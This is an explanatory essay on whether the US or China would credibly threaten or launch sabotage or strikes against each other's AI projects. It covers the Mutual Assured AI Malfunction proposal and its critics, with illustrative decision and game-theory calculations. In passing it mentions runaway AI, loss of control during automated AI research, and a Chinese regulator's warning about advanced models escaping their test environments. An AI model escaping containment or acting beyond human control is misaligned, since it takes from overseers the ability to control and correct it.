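# Would states carry out threats to attack a rival's AI development?

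## What a threat to attack an AI programme is and when it is believable

A threat to attack an AI programme is a warning from one government to another that it will sabotage or bomb the other's AI project if the project goes past a certain point. The idea arises from the rivalry between the United States and China over advanced AI. Several leading companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work. Superintelligence would go further and be far better than people at nearly all mental work. The first state to build such AI might gain a military lead that no one could undo, and a careless state might lose control of its AI. Either prospect gives a rival government a reason to stop the project by force, and some strategists expect the two countries to hold each other back by threatening to do so. This can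 work only if the threatened government believes the threat.

Suppose a government has threatened to attack a rival's AI programme if the rival starts fully automated AI research, in which large numbers of AI systems design and train their successors without human help. Its intelligence service now reports that the rival is weeks from starting, based on an intercepted conversation and the power consumption of two data centres. Analysts put the chance of a disastrous outcome at about three in ten. The head of government can order a cyberattack, which may delay the project by a few months, order a missile strike, which would do more damage but kill people inside a nuclear-armed country, or do nothing. The rival has come this far because it has already guessed which of these the government will choose.

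### The terms

Here, an attack is any hostile act meant to halt or delay an AI project, from covert sabotage to bombing. A strike is an attack with bombs, missiles or drones. An attack would normally be preventive, meaning that it would aim to stop a rival from gaining a future advantage rather than to head off an imminent attack by that rival. A red line is a declared or understood limit that, if crossed, is supposed to bring the threatened response.

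Deterrence means threatening a response to persuade someone not to act, while compellence means using threats to make someone act or stop. The government in the scene was practising deterrence as long as its rival had not begun. If the automated researchers had already been running for a month, a demand to switch them off would have been compellence. Strategists usually consider compellence harder because the target has to reverse itself publicly. Deterrence can be general, meaning a standing threat in quiet times, or immediate, meaning an attempt during a crisis to deter a specific challenge that is already under way.

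Credibility is the degree to which a rival believes that the threatening state would carry out its threat. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divides credibility into capability and will. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. Capability is the technical means to carry out the threat. Will, or resolve, is the readiness to use those means despite the harm that doing so would bring on the threatening state. A state can have one without the other. It may have accurate missiles but leaders whom nobody expects to fire them, or leaders who are desperate to act but have no way into the rival's networks.

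The essay lists capability and will among seven conditions for deterrence. Three others concern the red line. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and both sides must know where it lies. The last two are that the threatened harm must outweigh the rival's gain and that the rival must respond to incentives. MIRI considers the red line the weakest part of current proposals because AI capabilities advance broadly and gradually. Will is a separate problem that would remain even if every laboratory were open to inspection.

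The resolve a threat requires depends partly on whether it deters by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial convinces the rival that its project would fail, for example because its training runs would be sabotaged. Deterrence by punishment convinces the rival that success would leave it worse off, because the response would hit things it values beyond the project, such as a power grid or a naval base. Attacking those in reply to a training run invites a much larger war.

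### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for threats of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that any state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect rivals to sabotage the project before it nears completion, and they believe this is already the case, for reasons of national survival. Attacks would escalate from covert sabotage to overt cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival chances to back down and lets the attacker learn whether milder means suffice. Each state both makes such threats and faces them. As an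 example of a red line, Hendrycks has offered thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects that process to take months, which would leave rivals time to notice and disrupt it.

Whether rivals could carry out such an attack depends on facts that may change. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that such a stand-off stays stable only while states can monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Laboratories would need security strong enough to stop terrorists but too weak to stop a foreign government. They think visibility and the potential for sabotage are both probably high as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips.

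### The race in late 2026, and the threats made so far

By public measures, the United States leads China by a few months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long models that anyone can download took to match the best proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was 177 days behind. A Mozilla study found a similar gap, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap can look even smaller on a single index. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model appeared in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

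These figures cover models that companies have put on sale or announced. A government would more likely want to attack a project still inside a laboratory, and such rankings provide little information about those. By these figures, the United States is the leading state for now, and China, its closest rival, is the trailing state. The figures also suggest that a successful attack could matter without being very destructive. Because the lead is about three months, a four-month delay could change which country is ahead.

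The American and Chinese governments may want different things from AI even if the gap between their countries' products is narrow. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes found that China's motives are mixed. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, he wrote, but it is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley. He also warned that the arrival of AGI might not be a discrete or observable event, which would leave a leader unsure whether it was time to act.

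As of early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have publicly threatened to attack the other's AI projects. On the American side, the closest thing to a threat is advice from people outside government. Stokes recommends that Washington rehearse scenarios in which it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. His report discusses what a state that had fallen behind could do, including physical infiltration and cyberattack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the report's observation that conventional munitions can destroy data centres. Stokes accepts that such action could draw the two countries into all-out war.

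The sharpest reply from China also came from outside government. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), Hu Xijin, a retired editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, urged China to treat any strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and to retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States. He wrote that he spoke as a private citizen and that officials on neither side discuss such a showdown in public.

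Iran has come closer to an official threat against AI facilities. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack cables, data centres and AI sites in the region if heavy fighting with the United States resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). On 30 November, Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026) reported a similar warning about American-linked sites in the Middle East, this time if the White House ordered new strikes. The danger is real enough to affect investment. The United Arab Emirates has been revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI data centre since the Iran war, according to sources cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). But Rezaei's threat depended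 on renewed war, so it does not show that Iran would start a war to stop an AI project.

An undeclared threat may still deter. The United States has never stated exactly what it would do if China invaded Taiwan, but Chinese planners still have to plan for the possibility that it would intervene. With AI, though, governments have no shared understanding of what would trigger a response, so each has to guess where the other's red line is as well as whether it would act.

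### When a leader would attack

A simple calculation helps show what that guess involves. Let q be the chance that the rival's project, if left alone, causes a loss L, such as military subordination or a runaway AI. An attack reduces q by a fraction r. It also has a chance w of starting a war that causes a loss W, and it causes a direct loss c in money, lives and diplomatic damage.

If the leader waits, the expected loss is q × L. If the leader attacks, the remaining danger is q × (1 − r) × L, and to this one must add w × W + c. Attacking is the better choice when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

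q × r × L > w × W + c

Suppose an attack would halve the danger (r = 0.5), the loss and the war are equally bad (L = W = 100), the chance of war is one in ten (w = 0.1) and c = 2. The right-hand side is then 12. The leader attacks if q = 0.3, which makes the left-hand side 15, but not if q = 0.2, which makes it 10. The tipping point is q = 0.24, so two advisers whose estimates of q differ by a few percentage points can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. These numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured any of them, but they can show which quantities matter most. The table changes some of them and gives the value that q must exceed before the leader attacks.

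| Case | Values changed | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | none | 0.24 |
| Loss from the project ten times as bad | L = 1,000 | 0.024 |
| War ten times as bad | W = 1,000 | no possible value is enough |
| Both ten times as bad | L = W = 1,000 | 0.204 |
| Covert sabotage | r = 0.2, w = 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Large strike | r = 0.8, w = 0.3 | 0.40 |

The decision would be clear if only the project or only the war threatened catastrophe, but if both do, it is about as close as it was at the start. The last two rows also show how a leader at q = 0.3 might approve sabotage but refuse to bomb, even though bombing would remove four times as much of the danger.

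The calculation assumes a leader who weighs losses by their probability. It omits any penalty for backing down, such as an audience cost, which a leader incurs at home by making a public threat and not carrying it out. If inaction carried an audience cost of 3, the case for attacking at q = 0.2 would rise from 10 to 13, just enough to exceed 12.

### When the rival would stop

The rival faces a different sum, and cannot see the leader's. Let G be what it gains from finishing the project unharmed and K what it loses if attacked, both measured against stopping. If it believes that an attack will come with probability s, carrying on is worth (1 − s) × G − s × K. It does better to stop only when that figure is negative, that is, when:

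s > G / (G + K)

With G = 100 and K = 25, the rival stops only if s is above 0.8. With K = 100, an s above 0.5 is enough. A leader may therefore fail to deter a rival that has much to gain and little to lose, even if the rival knows the leader is more likely than not to attack.

The size of K depends on what the attack does. If it wrecks only the project, the rival loses its investment and some time. If it also punishes the rival, K is larger, but so is the attacker's own risk of war. If sabotage only delays the project, the rival may still end up better off than if it had stopped. K is then negative, the required belief rises above 1, and no threat of that attack can work, however credible. MIRI suspects that sabotage of AI would fall into this category. Developers can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy, and in the tabletop exercises MIRI's essay describes, American and Chinese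 teams regularly sabotaged each other's projects and slowed them without halting them. MIRI concedes that this is a small sample.

The two conditions are linked by s, the rival's estimate of the chance of attack. Suppose the rival knows every number in the starting case except the leader's estimate of q, which it thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. The leader attacks if its estimate is above 0.24, so the rival puts the chance of attack at 0.65. That would stop the rival if K were 100 but not if K were 25. Better intelligence about the leader's thinking could raise or lower s.

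### Where the views part

Some people believe that states would attack because their survival is at stake. They think the loss from a rival's success in AI would be so large that even a modest probability of it would be enough to make a state attack. Others hold that no leader would start a war over AI, because the damage from a war would be at least as large and is much easier to picture, while the probability of the loss from a rival's AI will always rest on contested forecasts. A third group finds only covert sabotage believable because it keeps the risk of war low, and accepts that sabotage may do little to set back the rival's programme.

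This disagreement is partly about evidence. Leaders' past decisions about rivals' nuclear programmes give some guide to how they treat a danger that has not yet arrived, but it is less clear how they would judge an AGI project, or whether an attack on a nuclear-armed state would stay limited. The views also differ on whether a government can make itself more resolute, or at least appear so. A public threat may bind the leader who makes it. A commitment device, which penalises backing down or makes it impossible, might do the same, as might brinkmanship, in which a government raises a shared risk of disaster to see which side gives way first. Some leaders have also hoped to gain by seeming irrational.

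The remaining disputes are about whether the rival takes a warning less seriously when nobody enforced an earlier one, which side it thinks has more to lose, and whether it would test the threat by approaching the red line in steps too small to justify a war.

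## The view that states would attack because their survival is at stake

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to attack a rival's bid for superintelligence because no state could be sure of surviving its success. Six months after they published the proposal, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety published *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They treat the urge to attack as something that superintelligence projects would provoke whether or not anyone adopted MAIM as a policy. The policy is meant to make that urge more orderly.

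### Why a rival could not afford to wait

They think a state that alone had superhuman AI scientists and engineers could quickly develop much better missile defences, new kinds of drones and highly destructive cyberweapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, and a state with such weapons might no longer have to fear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any single weapon than on the pace of development, because the leading state would keep fielding new breakthroughs faster than anyone could respond. They argue that this disadvantage, unlike the many military disadvantages states tolerate, would leave a state at its rival's mercy.

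Promises would not help much. In their example, an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, makes a related point that China would reject any agreement to slow AI that left it permanently in second place. He proposes threatening to restrict trade, so a person can accept this premise without concluding that any state would bomb a data centre.

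The lead does not have to be large at first. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the decisive jump to come from fully automated AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion. They cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on how different progress would be if a company could do a decade's research in a year. At that speed, a three-month head start would be worth two and a half years of research at the old pace. With so little human oversight, the process could also end with nobody in control. That would endanger the leading state's allies as well as its enemies, so even a government that trusted its rival's intentions would have a reason to stop the project.

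Together these steps make waiting look dangerous in itself. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that, unless states cooperate, poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs will push them towards early or mistaken escalation. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If this is right, a leader who holds back does not thereby get peace, and the earlier calculation of when to attack needs another term. Let v be the chance that war comes anyway if the leader waits, and let w now be the total chance of war if the leader attacks. Attacking is the better choice when:

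q × r × L > (w − v) × W + c

In the earlier case, where the rival's success and a war would each mean a loss of 1,000, a v of 0.05 lowers the threshold q must exceed from 0.204 to 0.104. Much of the case for MAIM's credibility therefore depends on a pessimistic view of what would happen if nobody attacked.

### Why the threat needs neither retaliation nor attribution

Nuclear threats have long had a credibility problem. Once a country has suffered a nuclear attack, firing back saves nobody, so an enemy may doubt that its leaders would do it. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM avoids this problem because the attack comes before the disaster and makes it less likely. They describe this as preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. A leader would only have to do what already served the country's interest, rather than take pointless revenge for the sake of consistency.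 In the calculation, r is above zero for an attack on the project but would be zero for revenge after the rival had finished.

This is a real advantage over a threat of pure punishment, but it only means that the attacking state does not need to retaliate. The state it attacks may well retaliate, and the calculation already includes that possibility as w × W.

Attribution matters less for a similar reason. A government that threatens nuclear retaliation has to know who attacked it, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the expectation of sabotage can deter a government from starting a huge training run even if nobody identifies the saboteur. An attacker may also prefer to stay hidden, since a victim that cannot identify its attacker will find it harder to retaliate.

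### Vague red lines and graduated attacks

Hendrycks and Khoja keep fully automated AI research as their red line but deny that deterrence requires a precise line announced in advance. They define deterrence as shaping a rival's perception of risk, and count deliberate ambiguity and continuing dialogue as ways to do this. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has defined "sufficiently", yet no state has brought down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people with undefined words such as "reasonable".

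The rival's own calculation gives this some support. If a rival will stop once it thinks an attack is more likely than not, a vague red line may make it stop well before the other government would have attacked, because its estimate of the risk rises as the project advances. A rival with less to lose will continue until an attack looks very likely, so a vague red line lets it advance a good deal further.

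The power-grid example has two weaknesses. The grid may have survived because no government has yet had enough reason to attack it. An attack that blacked out a country would also be obvious, leaving doubt only about the response, whereas governments might disagree about whether automated research had even begun. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines, such as "AGI", are too vague to work, but they expect talks between governments to sharpen the others over time. They suggest that if automated research led to superintelligence too quickly for a red line there to be useful, inspections could support earlier red lines with more room for error.

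Hendrycks and Khoja imagine a state that pursues superintelligence whatever the consequences. In their scenario, if talks fail, other states carry out escalating attacks to show that they are increasingly alarmed and prepared to go further. They reserve the severest sabotage for the riskiest methods, which gives the state a reason to choose safer ones. It may instead spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If it also refuses to negotiate or allow inspection, its opponents have evidence of hostile intent and a stronger justification for harsher action.

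A rival learns more about a leader's resolve from such an attack if an irresolute leader would be unlikely to order it. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it faces a resolute leader, one who would bomb the project if nothing else worked. A resolute leader would order covert sabotage nine times in ten, but sabotage carries little risk, so an irresolute leader would order it eight times in ten. An act of sabotage would then raise the rival's estimate only from 40 to 43 per cent. If a resolute leader would also order an open cyberattack nine times in ten, but an irresolute leader would risk it only one time in ten, the cyberattack alone would raise the estimate from 40 to 86 per cent. These figures are invented, but in general the early steps on the ladder are easy to take, so they give the rival little evidence of whether the state would take the later ones.

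Secrecy also makes sabotage less effective as a warning. Sabotage can delay a project even if the victim doesn't know who was responsible, but it can serve as a warning only if the victim recognises it as one. Engineers who find a corrupted training run may blame faulty hardware. An attacker who wants to show resolve has to give up some of the anonymity that made the attack safe.

### The claim that norms will adapt

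Hendrycks and Khoja concede that in 2025 few people regarded building superintelligence as a hostile act, but they expect this to change. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930. As security officials come to understand the stakes, they expect governments to become more watchful and more willing to accept sabotage as self-defence. A leader would then have little trouble justifying an attack to audiences at home or abroad. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war.

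They also think officials are further along than critics suppose. They say that many American national security analysts already know these arguments, and that it would be unwise to assume Chinese analysts do not. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and military cyber units prepare attacks on it, so some of the groundwork does not require leaders to change their minds.

Events in 2026 bear out part of this forecast. Connor Martin's September article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, described how incidents and warnings had brought the risk of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate. *We're all going to die?*, by the political scientist Gunitsky (2026), noted that China's state security minister had just written that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. China's internet regulator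 had also warned about advanced models escaping the closed environments where developers test them.

Officials on both sides are evidently paying attention, but they are still some way from accepting a norm that permits attacks. The minister reportedly worried about threats to infrastructure, which are more familiar than subjugation by a superintelligent rival and which a government can address with better defences. The nuclear precedent also suggests that such norms develop slowly. The American government embraced assured destruction in the 1960s, about two decades after the first atomic bombs, and by then leaders had seen what the weapons did to two cities. If the AI that Hendrycks and Khoja fear is only a few years away, officials would have to reach a comparable consensus much faster and without having seen what such AI can do.

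### Mutual sabotage as an equilibrium

Game theory can help check whether attacking follows from each state's interests. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, models the United States and China as two players on the way to AGI. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the two play only once. Mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone, both adopt a policy of sabotage.

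This result depends only on the order of the payoffs. The numbers below are illustrative and are not Root's. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is China's.

| | China refrains | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by holding back. Sabotage is better either way, and the same reasoning applies to China, so both sabotage and get 2 when they could have had 3. This result holds only if sabotaging a peaceful rival is worth more than sharing in the growth, presumably because it puts the saboteur ahead. It also requires that the two play only once, so neither has to worry about the next round.

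The first of these conditions is the doubtful one when both players have nuclear weapons. Suppose a state loses 1.5 in expected war damage if it starts a conflict, but loses nothing further if it answers an attack. Sabotaging a peaceful rival is now worth 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Sabotaging a rival that is already sabotaging is still worth 2, more than the 1 from holding back. Mutual restraint and mutual sabotage are now both equilibria, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, applies the same structure to nuclear powers that can each retaliate after a first strike.

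Other models of the AI race reach different answers in much the same way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates how high the costs must be before each combination of choices serves their self-interest. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. These models mainly show how much the answer depends on the payoffs, which nobody has measured.

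Root then adds AGI-related "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The effect of repetition is surprising, because in the textbook prisoner's dilemma it can sustain cooperation by letting each side punish the other later. When Root also adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation, cooperation can become possible. These risks give states a reason to work together, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja use the similar danger of losing control of AI to explain why states would attack. Hendrycks and Khoja would see the two as compatible, because they think the threat of sabotage would bring wary governments to accept inspections and enforceable limits.

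Even if Root's first model is right about the payoffs, it fits poorly with MAIM, because each state in the model sabotages the other whatever the other does. A deterrent threat has to be conditional, since a rival that expects sabotage even after it stops has no reason to stop. The threat therefore needs to come with a believable promise not to sabotage a rival that stops. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* makes such assurance part of an alternative to threats of preventive war.

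### From an interest in stopping a rival to an order to attack

If Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the stakes, a threatened government has a strong interest in stopping its rival before the project is finished. But its leader may still put off the order on any particular day, because next month's intelligence will be better and a milder measure or another round of talks may still work. Suppose each month of delay carries a one-in-ten chance that the last opportunity to attack passes unnoticed. A leader could reasonably wait a month for better information, but doing so four times in a row adds up to a 34 per cent risk of being too late.

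Alarm could also lead a government to speed up its own programme. An earlier RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models two countries that choose between a baseline pace and a faster one with less effort on safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and sabotage is not an option. When the perceived benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of hurrying, both tend to accelerate. In this model, fear of a rival's success leads to a race, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to lead to sabotage. The case for MAIM depends on leaders concluding that sabotage has fewer drawbacks than racing and is more likely to succeed.

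The view also requires leaders to conclude in time that their state's survival is at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes this condition in its restatement of the argument, saying that the deterrence regime would come about if all the relevant states were in the position its supporters describe and realised it. A leader might doubt that building AGI would give a rival geopolitical dominance, since, as CNAS observed, it would not do so automatically. The rival also has to judge what that leader believes, which may differ from what the leader's analysts have written.

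An attack depends on several conditions, so it can be unlikely even if each one is likely to be met. Suppose a leader must grasp the stakes, learn of the project in time, prefer an attack to the alternatives and then order it. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of an attack is about 41 per cent. That is too low to deter a rival that would stop only if an attack were more likely than not.

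Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that more than one state would have something to fear. If two governments each had a 41 per cent chance of attacking and decided independently, there would be a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them would attack. But their decisions would not really be independent. Both would be watching the same project with similar methods, and whatever made one hesitate might well make the other hesitate too.

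## The view that no leader would start a war over AI

Most governments treat training an AI model as ordinary business but would see a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, think MAIM can hold only if governments come to see frontier training runs or large data centres as acts of war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That could leave a government unprepared for a runaway AI, but it would also make a preventive war less likely.

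Even a leader who took superintelligence seriously would have to fear the response to an attack. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American government's 2018 review of its nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that a vague threat can deter. If so, such threats should also deter some of the attacks on which MAIM relies.

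Rendall and colleagues counter with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war. They think a leader might do so again to deny a rival a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's best AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Cuba is an imperfect precedent, though, because even with photographs of the Soviet missiles, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike some of his advisers wanted.

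### Too many targets

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), assessed MAIM in the month it appeared, and Mazarr has since restated its main objections. He doesn't consider the threat credible because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim could rebuild its data centres or move its training runs elsewhere. A leader who ordered a large strike would then be risking war for a small reduction in the danger.

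Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI is easy to disrupt. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

The two sides seem to have different aims in mind. To wipe out a three-month lead, an attacker might need to disable only the few sites that a project depends on most. To stop a country from ever building AGI, it would have to destroy much of an industry, and keep destroying it as the country rebuilt. Mazarr's objection is much stronger against the second kind of attack, but the first kind might have to be repeated within a year, risking war each time.

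Governments could also make the targets harder to disable. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening them. Another RAND publication, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), also relies on resilience to deter conflict over AI. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. If governments followed RAND's advice, the threat would lose credibility even if leaders were as resolute as before.

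### No obvious moment, and poor intelligence

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, and the victim can usually tell who was responsible. Wildeford and Delaney find no equally clear signal in AI development, where a rival can advance by small steps, perhaps in concealed data centres. MIRI objects that even the red line Hendrycks and Khoja propose, fully automated AI research, might be crossed only days or weeks before superintelligence, too late for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the interval at months to years.

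That reply addresses how long a leader would have to act once a rival crossed the line, but it may be harder to tell when the line has been crossed. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, and that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress have arguably begun. If companies hand over research to AI one task at a time, a leader will have to choose a date when assistance became automation. Advisers who wanted to wait could always say that humans were still making some of the decisions.

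Leaders would also have only weak evidence of a rival's progress. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on it could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM requires states to watch each other's progress and that this is harder than its proposers acknowledge. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently wrong, so even a spy who stole a laboratory's own test results might not learn how dangerous its system was.

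A leader who waited for better evidence might lose the chance to attack. Mazarr argues that a rival that had already reached superintelligence could use it to block an attack. The leader would therefore have to act early, when the evidence was weakest.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. Rehman and colleagues fear that MAIM would make matters worse because each side would study the other with near-paranoid intensity, leading to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". This warning is hard to reconcile with their claim that the threat is not credible, because a hair-trigger balance is dangerous only if somebody might attack. Both can be true if a leader would refuse to attack after calm deliberation but might do so in a panic. However, a panicked attack would be a poor deterrent because it might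 hit a rival that had already stopped its AI development.

### A rival with little more to lose

In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat might still fail even if the leader would attack, because a state that halted its AI development would lose essentially what an attack would take from it, the programme. K, the rival's extra loss from being attacked, would then be close to zero. If finishing unharmed is worth 100 to the rival and K is 2, the chance of attack, s, must exceed 0.98 before the rival does better to stop. With K = 0, s would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the rival might as well continue and hope that the attack failed or never came, however likely it thought the attack was.

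The objection depends on what the rival has to give up. A government told to halt all AI development would have little left to protect, but Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at fully automated research. A state that stopped there could keep its data centres and go on selling AI products. It would lose that business if a strike destroyed the data centres. If the business were worth 50, an s above 0.67 would be enough to deter the state. Covert sabotage that ruined a training run but left the buildings standing would bring K back towards zero. The objection is therefore strongest against threats of the mildest attacks, which a leader would be most willing to order.

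Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe a state would press on whatever the consequences if it expected a strong response. They also argue that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project, because threats can still raise the rival's costs and steer it towards less dangerous methods.

A threat can steer the rival even when K is zero, because the rival is choosing between two ways of continuing. Suppose that automated research is worth 100 to it if nobody attacks, and that a slower method under close human supervision is worth 60 and carries only a 20 per cent chance of attack. The slower method has an expected value of 48. Automated research has an expected value of (1 − s) × 100, so the rival prefers the slower method once it thinks s is above 0.52, even though no threat would make it stop altogether.

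How much the threatening state gains from this depends on what it fears. If it fears losing control of AI, a safer method addresses the problem directly. If it fears being dominated by its rival, the slower method gives it time to catch up, but the rival may still develop advanced AI first.

### Why falling behind might be survivable

The sceptics also question how much a state would lose if its rival succeeded. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Biology and strategic decision-making may be too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. In other fields, scientists will still have to validate discoveries and factories will still have to make the products, which could take years. If so, the leading state would never have a single moment when it could impose its will on everyone else. Wildeford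 and Delaney add that the trailing state might steal the leader's model and so remain competitive even if its own industry could not keep up.

This would be less reassuring if automated research sped up progress as much as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Mazarr's point about factories is also weaker for cyberweapons, which need no production line. He accepts that his conclusion would change if a single profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence.

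In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons might protect a state even if its rival gained a large lead. Nuclear weapons changed international politics, in his account, because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of America's, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. America's far larger arsenal has not given it any noticeable ability to make North Korea stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon therefore doubts that rapid economic growth from AGI would let one nuclear power conquer or dictate to another.

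A state could escape this situation only if AGI gave it either a first strike that disarmed its enemy or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at nearly the same time. That involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If 1,000 independent steps were all necessary and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the operation would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. The enemy could make the strike harder by using decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop the enemy from smuggling small nuclear bombs into the state's territory.

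Fearon's argument greatly weakens the case for attacking. In the earlier example, the rival's success and a war would each mean a loss of 1,000, and a leader would attack if the chance of the loss from the rival's success was above 0.204. If nuclear weapons cut that loss to 200, the leader would not attack even if the loss was certain. A war would still mean a loss of 1,000, because the rival has nuclear weapons too.

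Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can set such limits. They compare people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had already considered this kind of objection. He argued that if people may imagine any capability that physics allows, there is no protection against anything, and the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research immediately. He thinks it more useful to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. That is a sensible way to plan, but a leader could worry without being sure that Fearon is wrong. A leader who thought Fearon had a three-in-four chance of being right would put the expected loss at 400, and would attack if the chance of incurring that loss was above 0.51.

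Fearon's argument also addresses only one of the two dangers that motivate MAIM, which is what a government with AGI could do to another government. He says he has no considered view on the other, AI systems that threaten security on their own. A nuclear arsenal deters a rival that has cities to lose, but it does little to reassure a leader who expects the rival to lose control of its AI.

### What leaders believe

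Even if Fearon is right about what AGI can do, leaders may disagree. Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the volume that deterrence depends less on AGI's real effects, or on how soon it arrives, than on what leaders believe about them. A state whose nuclear forces were safe might still attack if its leader thought they were about to become useless. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

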